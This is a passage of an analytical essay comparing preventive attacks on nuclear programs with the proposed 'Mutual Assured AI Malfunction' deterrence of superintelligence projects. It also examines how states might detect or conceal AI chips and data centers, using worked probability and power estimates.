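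This forecast proved partly right in the wars of 2025 and 2026, since Iran's enriched uranium probably survived. But the bombing stopped the enrichment plants known to be working, and Iran, which had reason to fear another attack, made no visible repairs. Fuhrmann and Kreps had also thought an attack unlikely because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, but that was no longer quite true by June 2025, since the two had exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024.

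Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and several hit the same plant in the same war. For instance, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, starting in 1984. Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a raid would delay 80% of programs that depend on one plant, but only 20% of programs with many plants. If governments attack only the first kind, the historical success rate will be 80%, four times the rate to expect from attacking the second kind. The record also leaves out threats that worked without an attack.

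### Who hides, and what happens when they are caught

In Narang's theory, a state's vulnerability to attack helps determine how it seeks a bomb. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022) describes the theory as a series of questions, taken in order until an answer determines the state's strategy.

| Question | Answer | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state face an acute security threat? | No | Develop useful technology without seeking a bomb | Brazil |
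| Does a great power formally guarantee its security? | Yes | Prepare in case the guarantee fails | Japan |
| Do its domestic politics support a bomb? | No | Keep the option open | Sweden |
| Could other states stop it by force or economic pressure? | No | Sprint | United States |
| Does a major power shelter it anyway? | Yes | Build under that protection | Pakistan |
| | No | Hide | Syria |

According to MIT News, the model correctly predicts more than 85% of the historical cases. If the theory is right, a threat of attack makes it too dangerous for a state to sprint openly for a bomb, but doesn't remove its reasons for wanting one. A state without a protector therefore has to work in secret or give up.

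South Africa is the only state that got a bomb by hiding its program. The other nine successful states either sprinted or had a major power's protection. If the nine states that tried and failed all hid their programs, hiding worked once in ten attempts.

Narang expects the discovery of a hidden program to set off a crisis, as the great powers try to end it. But discovery does not always lead to an attack. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and, according to Fuhrmann, asked the United States to help attack the Y Plant, a key South African nuclear installation. The United States was not interested, and South Africa went on to build its weapons in the 1980s. It benefited from rivals that could not agree to act, as well as from secrecy.

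Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had explored getting a bomb, so his theory cannot explain why most states never did. If some governments never start because they fear attack, the sample omits them, and threats look less effective than they are.

A program's failure is also weak evidence that a threat worked. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, judged that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, while Libya's program failed repeatedly over three decades. Iraq came much closer to a weapon than Libya did, even though Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor and nobody had bombed Libya's plants.

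### Why poor information leads to preventive war

In a model by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, a state pays for a weapons program now, but the program shifts the balance of power only later. If a rival could detect every program as soon as it began, it could always threaten to attack before the weapon was ready. The state would then lose its investment, so it would never start a program. Peace would hold no matter how much the weapon would have shifted the balance of power.

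In practice the rival may miss a program, so the state may gamble on finishing one in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. The state can promise not to build a weapon, but the rival has little reason to believe a promise that nobody can check. Debs and Monteiro conclude that preventive war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the cost of war.

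In a simple model, the rival gains from attacking if *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that a program exists, *H* is the harm the rival expects from a finished weapon, and *C* is the losses it expects from the war. If *H* is 20 times *C*, the rival gains from attacking whenever *p* is above 5%.

Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American leaders expected to win a war against Iraq easily, as they had in 1991, and thought a nuclear-armed Saddam would be safe from attempts to overthrow him. After the September 11 attacks, they also had less faith that their intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, and feared that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. So even a small chance that Iraq had a nuclear program seemed to justify a war. North Korea had a program, but a war there would have been more dangerous, because it could do great damage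 to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. A bomb would also have changed less, because the United States already had few options against North Korea.

The political scientist David Lake agreed that Iraq's inability to make a believable promise was a fundamental cause of the war, but he also blamed bias and self-delusion. He thought Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs, and Saddam failed to see how determined the United States was. Debs and Monteiro answered that Saddam had a risky but rational plan to rely on Russia or France to prevent an invasion and, if that failed, to inflict enough casualties to turn Americans against the war.

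Debs and Monteiro's account explains the American fear better than it explains how Washington treated the evidence. They describe the results of the last inspections as ambiguous, but IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council on March 7, 2003, that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. Debs and Monteiro also concede that their framework cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so harmful. If that harm, *H*, is large enough, almost any remaining doubt justifies an attack.

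### What an empty search proves

How much a rival should be reassured by a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a real program. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that another state has a secret program. Its search would find a real program 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. Of 1,000 such states, 200 would have programs, and the search would miss 20 of them. It would also find nothing in the 800 states without programs. So the chance that a state has a program after an empty search is 20 out of 820, or about 2.4%.

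If the search would find only half of real programs, it would miss 100 of them. The chance that a program exists despite an empty search would then be 100 out of 900, or 11%.

A government that attacks whenever the chance of a hidden program exceeds 5% would leave the state alone if the first search found nothing, but attack if the second, weaker search found nothing. Across all 900 cases where the weaker search found nothing, it would attack eight innocent states for every one with a hidden program.

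With these numbers, a search has to be at least 79% reliable to bring the chance down to 5%. If the government becomes more fearful and attacks whenever the chance exceeds 1%, as Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine" implied, the search has to be 96% reliable. The search with a 90% success rate would then no longer protect an innocent state.

A rival judges how reliable inspections are partly by their past failures. The discoveries in Iraq in 1991 showed that inspectors could visit a site for years and miss an enrichment program, which made later clean inspections less convincing in every country. One state's success at hiding can therefore get another state attacked. It also weakens the threat of attack as a deterrent, because a state gains no safety by forgoing a weapons program if it expects to be attacked even when inspectors find nothing.

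### When inspection helps an attacker

More thorough inspections could help detect hidden programs, but they can also make a state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security, and often no level of monitoring does both.

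Suppose inspectors need access to 80% of a state's sensitive sites to reassure a rival, but access to more than 60% would give the rival a good target list. The state will refuse what the rival demands, even if it has nothing to hide. Suppose instead that the state buries its most important sites so deeply that knowing where they are helps an attacker much less. It might then safely open up to 85% of its sensitive sites, so hardening, though usually a sign of distrust, would allow an inspection agreement that suits both sides, anywhere between 80% and 85%.

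Iraq's experience in the 1990s gave states a reason to worry that inspections could help an attacker. US intelligence used the UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, according to press reports that American officials partly confirmed in 1999. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq to weaken its banned weapons programs. The same concern applies to Iran, which has refused since 2025 to let inspectors into its bombed plants.

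A state that refuses inspections only because it fears attack can still raise suspicion and so make an attack more likely. An inspection agency that keeps its findings confidential can help, but only if the state trusts it not to share them with a potential attacker.

### The cheater's dilemma

A state that hid a program and later ended it also faces what Braut-Hegghammer calls the "cheater's dilemma". To prove that it has stopped, it has to admit what it did. But the admission also proves that its earlier declarations were false, which invites punishment and makes its new declarations harder to believe.

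The search example shows how admitting past cheating can lead to an attack. Suppose the admission causes a rival to raise its initial estimate of the chance of a current program from 20% to 40%. If a search that would detect a program 90% of the time then finds nothing, the remaining chance is about 6% instead of 2.4%. The search would have prevented an attack without the admission, but now it does not.

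In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned chemical, biological and missile stocks without keeping adequate records, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. After Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq made new disclosures that showed inspectors how much it had withheld, and the UN kept its sanctions in place.

Researchers disagree about how much Saddam wanted to preserve doubt about whether he still had a nuclear program. Debs and Monteiro note that he refused to acknowledge that the program was gone, and they cite the Iraq Survey Group's conclusion that he wanted Iran, Israel and his own population to remain unsure. Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on the dilemma Iraq faced, and on officials who feared punishment and did not fully carry out orders to cooperate. Her explanation accounts better for the years in which Iraq tried to satisfy inspectors and failed. Both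 explanations may hold for different years and officials, and in either case Iraq would have looked guilty from outside. American officials also believed false claims from sources such as Curveball.

A new government can escape the dilemma by blaming its predecessor. In 2026, Syria's new rulers told the IAEA about uranium that Assad had hidden. The disclosure did them little harm because they had overthrown him. South Africa waited until 1993 to announce its nuclear weapons, after it had dismantled them.

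### When threats restrain, delay or spur a program

Threats of attack are most likely to restrain a state that expects its rivals to find a program and not to attack if it stops. Iran and Libya in 2003 come closest to this. But the threat of force was only one of several pressures on each, and Iran reduced its weapons work but did not end it.

An attack can delay a program if it destroys a plant the state cannot easily replace. According to Shaw, Narang recommends delaying programs to buy time for political change, and weakening domestic support for a bomb. Bombing may cause a delay but make that support harder to weaken. If a state had only kept its options open because its politicians disagreed about a bomb, an attack may make the threat clearer, and the politicians may then agree to build one. In Narang's sequence of questions, those changes move the state closer to hiding its program.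 Iraq after 1981 is the closest historical example, although its interest in enrichment predated the raid.

The best time to attack also tends to come when the evidence of a weapons program is weak. Israel struck al-Kibar before the reactor started up, while American analysts still had low confidence that it was meant for weapons. A government that strikes this early will sometimes bomb a state that had not decided to build a weapon, and the attack may give that state a reason to build one.

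## Deterring superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed using the threat of preventive attack to restrain artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could discourage states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

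The idea of attacking data centers predates MAIM. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and said its members should be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such a plan assumes outsiders can monitor AI progress and stop it in time. Most of the dispute over MAIM concerns the same two assumptions.

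### Why a rival's project would be a threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival could control it. A state that kept control might develop weapons that could overwhelm every other army and even make nuclear deterrents useless. If it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone, including that state's allies. A promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure other states, because no one could enforce it once the technology existed. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they add that Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, so Vladimir Putin would have his own reasons to threaten sabotage.

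*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the danger to come mainly from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems, without people. A short lead could then become a large one. If automated research did ten years' work in one, a six-month lead would amount to five years of research at the old pace.

Rivals would respond first with espionage, then with covert sabotage, then with overt cyberattacks. After that, they might strike data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low on this escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

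Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the default condition because they think states already have the motive and the means. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, lists the weaknesses of current projects: huge data centers that give off a lot of heat, lax security at most AI companies, and fragile supply chains for the best chips. Intelligence agencies and military cyber commands also routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them, so MAIM does not require a treaty first.

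*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that states will sabotage rivals' superintelligence projects. It also recommends policies to make this situation safer, such as talks about which projects would provoke an attack, data centers far from cities, and eventually inspections. Even if the forecast is right, the recommendation could be wrong, because states may sabotage one another's projects without making anyone safer.

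### What the authors say about hiding and hardening

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state probably could not escape the threat of sabotage by hiding its project. Some Americans have called for a government crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project, but according to the paper, satellites would spot such a large project even in a remote desert.

They also think burying a data center is impractical, because it would cost far more than building on the surface and take three to five times as long. If a surface data center took two years, an underground one would take six to ten, and rivals could watch the digging. Burying it also wouldn't protect it from hackers or disloyal employees.

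The MAIM paper therefore calls for states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, which reverses the usual military advice. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardened its project while refusing talks and inspections would give others "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. In a comment under an article by two of MAIM's critics, one defender of the paper suggested that states could threaten to attack any project that tried to build a large underground data center. This red line would at least be visible, because the project would have to excavate.

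Hardening data centers is weak evidence of hostile intent if innocent states also have reason to do it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is seeking dominance. If 80% of states that sought dominance would harden their data centers, and 60% of other states would do so out of fear of sabotage, then seeing the state harden its data centers should raise the rival's estimate only to 25%. An agreement not to harden would make hardening more suspicious, but only if states trusted the agreement enough to leave their own projects exposed.

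### What a rival would have to know

To carry out the threat, a rival would have to know that a project exists, where it is, how close it is to the forbidden threshold and, after an attack, whether the sabotage worked. In 2007 American analysts knew that Syria had a reactor, where it was and that it was almost ready. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, nobody outside Iran could establish how much of the enriched uranium was left.

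An AI project's stage of development is harder to judge than a reactor's. A data center looks much the same from outside whether the AI models running in it are answering customers' questions or designing their successors. An attacker might also destroy the building without knowing whether a copy of the model survived elsewhere.

Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of being right about each of the four questions, given that it was right about the earlier ones. Its chance of being right about all four would be 66%. If it had only a 50% chance of judging the threshold correctly, its chance of being right about all four would fall to 36%, even with good satellites.

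### Can anyone observe progress?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that they cannot, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that computing capacity, chips and data centers are the easiest to count but may not show how far a project has advanced. New algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model built far more cheaply than comparable American ones.

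The speed of AI progress and the number of developers make the problem worse. A rival might not understand a breakthrough until after it had happened, and Arnold counted at least a dozen American organizations developing advanced models, some of them at several sites. He expects the United States to have more trouble watching China than China has watching the United States, because Chinese companies work closely with a state that can monitor its own citizens much more freely.

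Arnold considers two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, take this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China was dominant. If each side also fears that the other is about to attack by mistake, both have a reason to attack first.

Espionage could reduce these errors but cause others. A spy who copies a rival's research to measure its progress has also stolen the research, and the victim can't tell which the spy intended. The defender of MAIM who commented on the critics' article worried less about theft, because stealing a model narrows the gap between the two states and so reduces the need for sabotage.

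An article from West Point's Modern War Institute compares this problem with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the explosion on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. According to the article, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence, and governments might take some time to agree that it existed.

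Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and inspections would reduce the danger. That is a reasonable defense against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't answer Arnold's objection, because it doesn't show that a rival would recognize the right moment to act.

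Inspections might help, but Abecassis thinks the plan for getting them is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. To make that threat credible, they would first have to detect a violation, which might require the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move to inspection when they want something more reliable. This could work while companies guard their secrets badly, but it would work less well if they improved their security first, which fear of sabotage would encourage them to do.

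### Drawing the red line

A red line is an act that a state says will trigger its response. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern this line. Nobody should be able to do what the threat forbids without crossing the line, the state making the threat must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, such as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the latest possible moment to react. A state could also approach the line by what strategists call salami slicing, automating a little more of its research each month so that no single step seemed worth a war.

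Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, is also difficult. Companies usually improve many abilities at once, so a model they train to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Its developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, and they may find ways to extend its abilities after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge the model's current and potential abilities from a distance.

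The lateness of the line matters more if the recursion is fast. Suppose a rival takes three months to notice a recursion and two more to decide and attack. The attack would come a month before superintelligence if the recursion took six months, but two months after it if the recursion took three. Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

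Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. If talks failed to make a threshold clear, a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

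As the power grid example illustrates, a threat can be vague and still deter. But the example leaves out the harder problem of detection. If an enemy shut down the American power grid, everyone would know within minutes, and the only doubt would be how the United States would respond. With automated AI research, a rival may not know whether the forbidden act has happened. So MAIM does not necessarily need a precise threshold, but it still needs a threshold that rivals can monitor.

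Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or at gathering large numbers of them in one place. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily, but states would have to give up or postpone many benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja don't reject earlier lines and say inspections could help enforce them. The remaining disagreement is mainly over how much AI development to prevent.

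### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a state that its project will fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be effective enough for this, because developers can restart from a saved copy of a model and their hardware may be spread over many sites under different owners. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the policy war games he has joined, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he has never seen this halt development, though he admits the sample is small.

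Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, that a state gains little by obeying the threat, because it loses its program whether it obeys or is attacked.

That objection is strongest for projects already under way. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 points and must spend 20 to build it. If sabotage would stop the project 90% of the time, a state that has not started should expect to gain 10 points and spend 20, so it should stay out. But a state that has already spent the 20 can't recover them by stopping, and it can still expect to gain 10 by continuing. The threat no longer deters it unless an attack would make it lose something besides the project.

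If sabotage would work only half the time, even a state that had not started a project would expect to gain 30 points by starting one. Denial alone would deter such a state only if sabotage had a better than 80% chance of stopping the project, and the required chance rises with the value of the prize. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes that prize as world dominance. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would need the threat of punishment as well, which carries a greater risk of war.

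Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats could push a project toward slower and less risky methods, and make it spend money on protection instead of research. They also say powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A delay of that length would be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. But this is a weaker claim than the paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a regime that only slows projects still leaves a state free to pursue superintelligence.

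A state building superintelligence might also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that accepting American dominance is safer than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If such a threat protects the power grid, it might also protect data centers, and then China could not credibly threaten to sabotage them.

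Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, because MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. An anonymous attacker has less reason to fear retaliation. But staying anonymous limits the attacker's options, since it would be hard to disguise the origin of a missile strike.

### What the nuclear analogy leaves out

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear red line, visible missiles, and weapons that would survive a first strike. They find that each of the seven is either missing or doubtful in MAIM.

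Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before a rival's project succeeds. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which they call preemption although it was preventive. Their reply answers some objections, including the one about identifying the attacker. But it also gives up what made waiting safe under MAD, which was that a state could still retaliate after being attacked.

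*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the fixed cost of acting. If I is 10 and D is 100, a strike that would disarm the rival 90% of the time pays once the prize is worth about 22. If it would succeed only 10% of the time, the prize must be worth 1,000. Weapons that can survive a strike therefore make both sides more willing to wait.

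The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) in which the loser has no such protection. The winner either dominates the loser completely or loses control of the AI, which ruins both. The model supports MAIM's premise that states would be tempted to act before a rival succeeded. It also suggests they would be much more nervous than nuclear powers with secure arsenals.

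Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes a similar criticism, that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. It also repeats the RAND commentary's warning that uncertainty about a rival's progress could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that limited visibility and uncertain sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD. The reply that MAIM need not work exactly like MAD therefore leaves the doubt about its stability unanswered.

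### The alternatives proposed in 2026

RAND researchers have since proposed protecting AI projects instead of leaving them exposed. In an essay from early 2026, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development. The two countries would also improve their intelligence on each other and stay roughly level in AI. He would have the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its computing infrastructure to make an attack unattractive, which is the opposite of what the MAIM paper advises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favors a resilient AI industry and defenses against AI-enabled weapons over limits on progress.

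Mazarr's plan also has an observability problem, because a state that hides its computing capacity makes it harder for others to confirm that it is only keeping level with them. He thinks this matters less because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest. If he is wrong, rivals may have promised restraint toward a project they can no longer measure.

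Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more, using China as the state that threatens sabotage. This is the product of three probabilities. The first is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its power or its government if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, the paper gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months and, if that also holds, a 60% chance that Washington would back down instead of risking a world war.

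By Delaney's own definitions, the chance of such a delay should be higher than 25%. His first two estimates already give 42%, since the second one includes the delay. The 25% is the chance that sabotage causes a delay and the United States also gives way. Neither figure counts the outcome MAIM is mainly meant to produce, in which the United States expects sabotage and never starts the race. Delaney also notes that the estimates depend on one another, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

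The arguments have changed less than the proposals. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still cited the 2025 essays from MIRI, RAND, and Wildeford and Delaney for the opposing views. Much of the dispute is about how fast AI would improve once it automated its own research. If the transition took days, rivals could not react in time, and if it took many years, they could probably catch up without attacking. MAIM depends on a pace in between, and Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

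## What an AI project can hide, and what gives it away

To carry out a threat of sabotage, a rival has to know where a project keeps its computing capacity (compute) and what its AI can do. Finding compute is much like finding a reactor, because chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Judging what an AI can do is more like judging a government's intentions, since most of the evidence is inside the project's computers or known only to its staff.

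### Who owns the world's AI chips

The earliest trace of a large AI project is its purchase of chips, which only a few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how states might enforce limits on AI development. They note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They judge that no state could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. That makes chips easier to control at the source than centrifuges, which Kemp thought nearly all states could build without foreign help.

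Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten start from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest belonged to owners in China, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

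The bound is weakened by the fact that a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Epoch had located facilities housing only about 15% of the chips, or three million, though it had searched only for large sites. At least 12.7 million more had a known owner but were not in any facility on Epoch's list. A company working for its government could put some of its chips in a secret site without changing the ownership count. The bound therefore applies better to a project that bought its chips anonymously than to one run by a well-known company.

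The estimates also have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they rest on sellers' revenue, company disclosures and outside analysts, and that China's total leaves out smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to a million "chips", but Epoch usually measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, would count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

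Buying chips in secret would also leave a money trail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites a price of $30,000 for an H100, so a million of them would cost $30 billion, not counting the buildings. The paper adds that data centers need many other specialized parts, and suppliers' records of these could expose a hidden site.

Ownership is an even poorer guide to who is using the chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from such companies. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses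 it. A project can therefore be secret even if it runs in a publicly known data center.

### What a data center shows from outside

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from cleared land in satellite images or from local permits. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, unless it is cloudy, while sharper ones come irregularly. Epoch AI assumes that installing racks and connecting the network takes another 150 days after the roof is finished. A rival watching an undisguised site should therefore have months of warning.

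Cooling equipment gives the best outside measure of a site's size. Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how fast the fans run. They were nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch knew the true figure. But these methods were developed for companies that apply for permits and often advertise their projects, which a government trying to hide a site would not do.

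Cooling also distinguishes a data center from other buildings, but less clearly as the site gets smaller. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43% of American commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. So a row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual. The next table gives their assessment of sites nobody has tried to hide.

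| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What else resembles it | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospital campuses | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | No distinctive sign |

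The boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents rests mainly on one public test from 2025, in which a computer program tried to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and other sources, but the test did not involve deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state is actively hiding its sites, nobody can rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

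Electricity records are a partial check on satellite images and are most useful alongside them, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw far too much electricity. A data center draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But this check depends on the local utility sharing its records, and other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, have the same steady demand. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Intercepted data traffic adds less, since the heavy data exchange during training stays inside the cluster.

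Some proposed agreements would require detecting far smaller clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one treaty proposal from 2025 calls for monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is about one six-hundredth of the size that public methods can reliably find.

### A million chips in one place or 130

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. A million would need about 1.3 gigawatts, and housing them together would create one of the world's most conspicuous industrial sites. Splitting them among 10-megawatt sites would require about 130 sites, each with about 7,700 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, so the project would add 10% to 39% to the total.

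These figures are approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of one megawatt per 1,000 chips would give 100 sites. An estimate of 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips, which includes more of the network equipment, would give 150. The number of sites falls as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips made two years later could do the same work with about 0.5 gigawatts, or 51 sites.

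A million H100s would be enough for serious work. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.6 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The hidden project would use about two-thirds as much electricity as OpenAI did at the end of 2025. But it would be small compared with an all-out national effort. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculated that the United States could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it pooled its companies' resources, so a hidden million would have less than 4% of that compute. The national project was projected to draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and the paper did not specify how secret it would be.

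Splitting a training run over many sites makes it less efficient. Usually, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the groups then exchange their changes to keep the copies identical. This exchange is slower between cities than inside one building, so chips may sit idle while they wait. Google trained its first Gemini models this way across several data centers, using an estimated 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Researchers have also found ways to exchange changes less often, though mostly in smaller experiments.

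The efficiency a state would lose by splitting a training run across 130 sites is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart give a hypothetical example in which splitting a run across 20 sites raises its cost by 30%, and argue that a government could afford this. If a project needed 30% more chips to make up for the lost efficiency, it would need 1.3 million chips, 1.7 gigawatts of power and 169 sites instead of 130. It would also need fast data links between the sites. Running finished models across many sites should lose less efficiency than training them that way, because copies that answer separate questions need to exchange little data. A project that relied on thousands of copies of a model doing research in parallel might therefore be easier to spread out than the training run that produced the model.

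Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a single cluster of 5,000, which would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Hiding a million chips in 200 such clusters would be much harder. Even with 130 sites, each with only a 1% chance of discovery per year, a rival would have a 73% chance of finding at least one within a year. The project would lose less than 1% of its compute if that site were destroyed, so dispersal would do much more to keep the project running than to keep it secret. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for buildings.

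### Data centers under the sea

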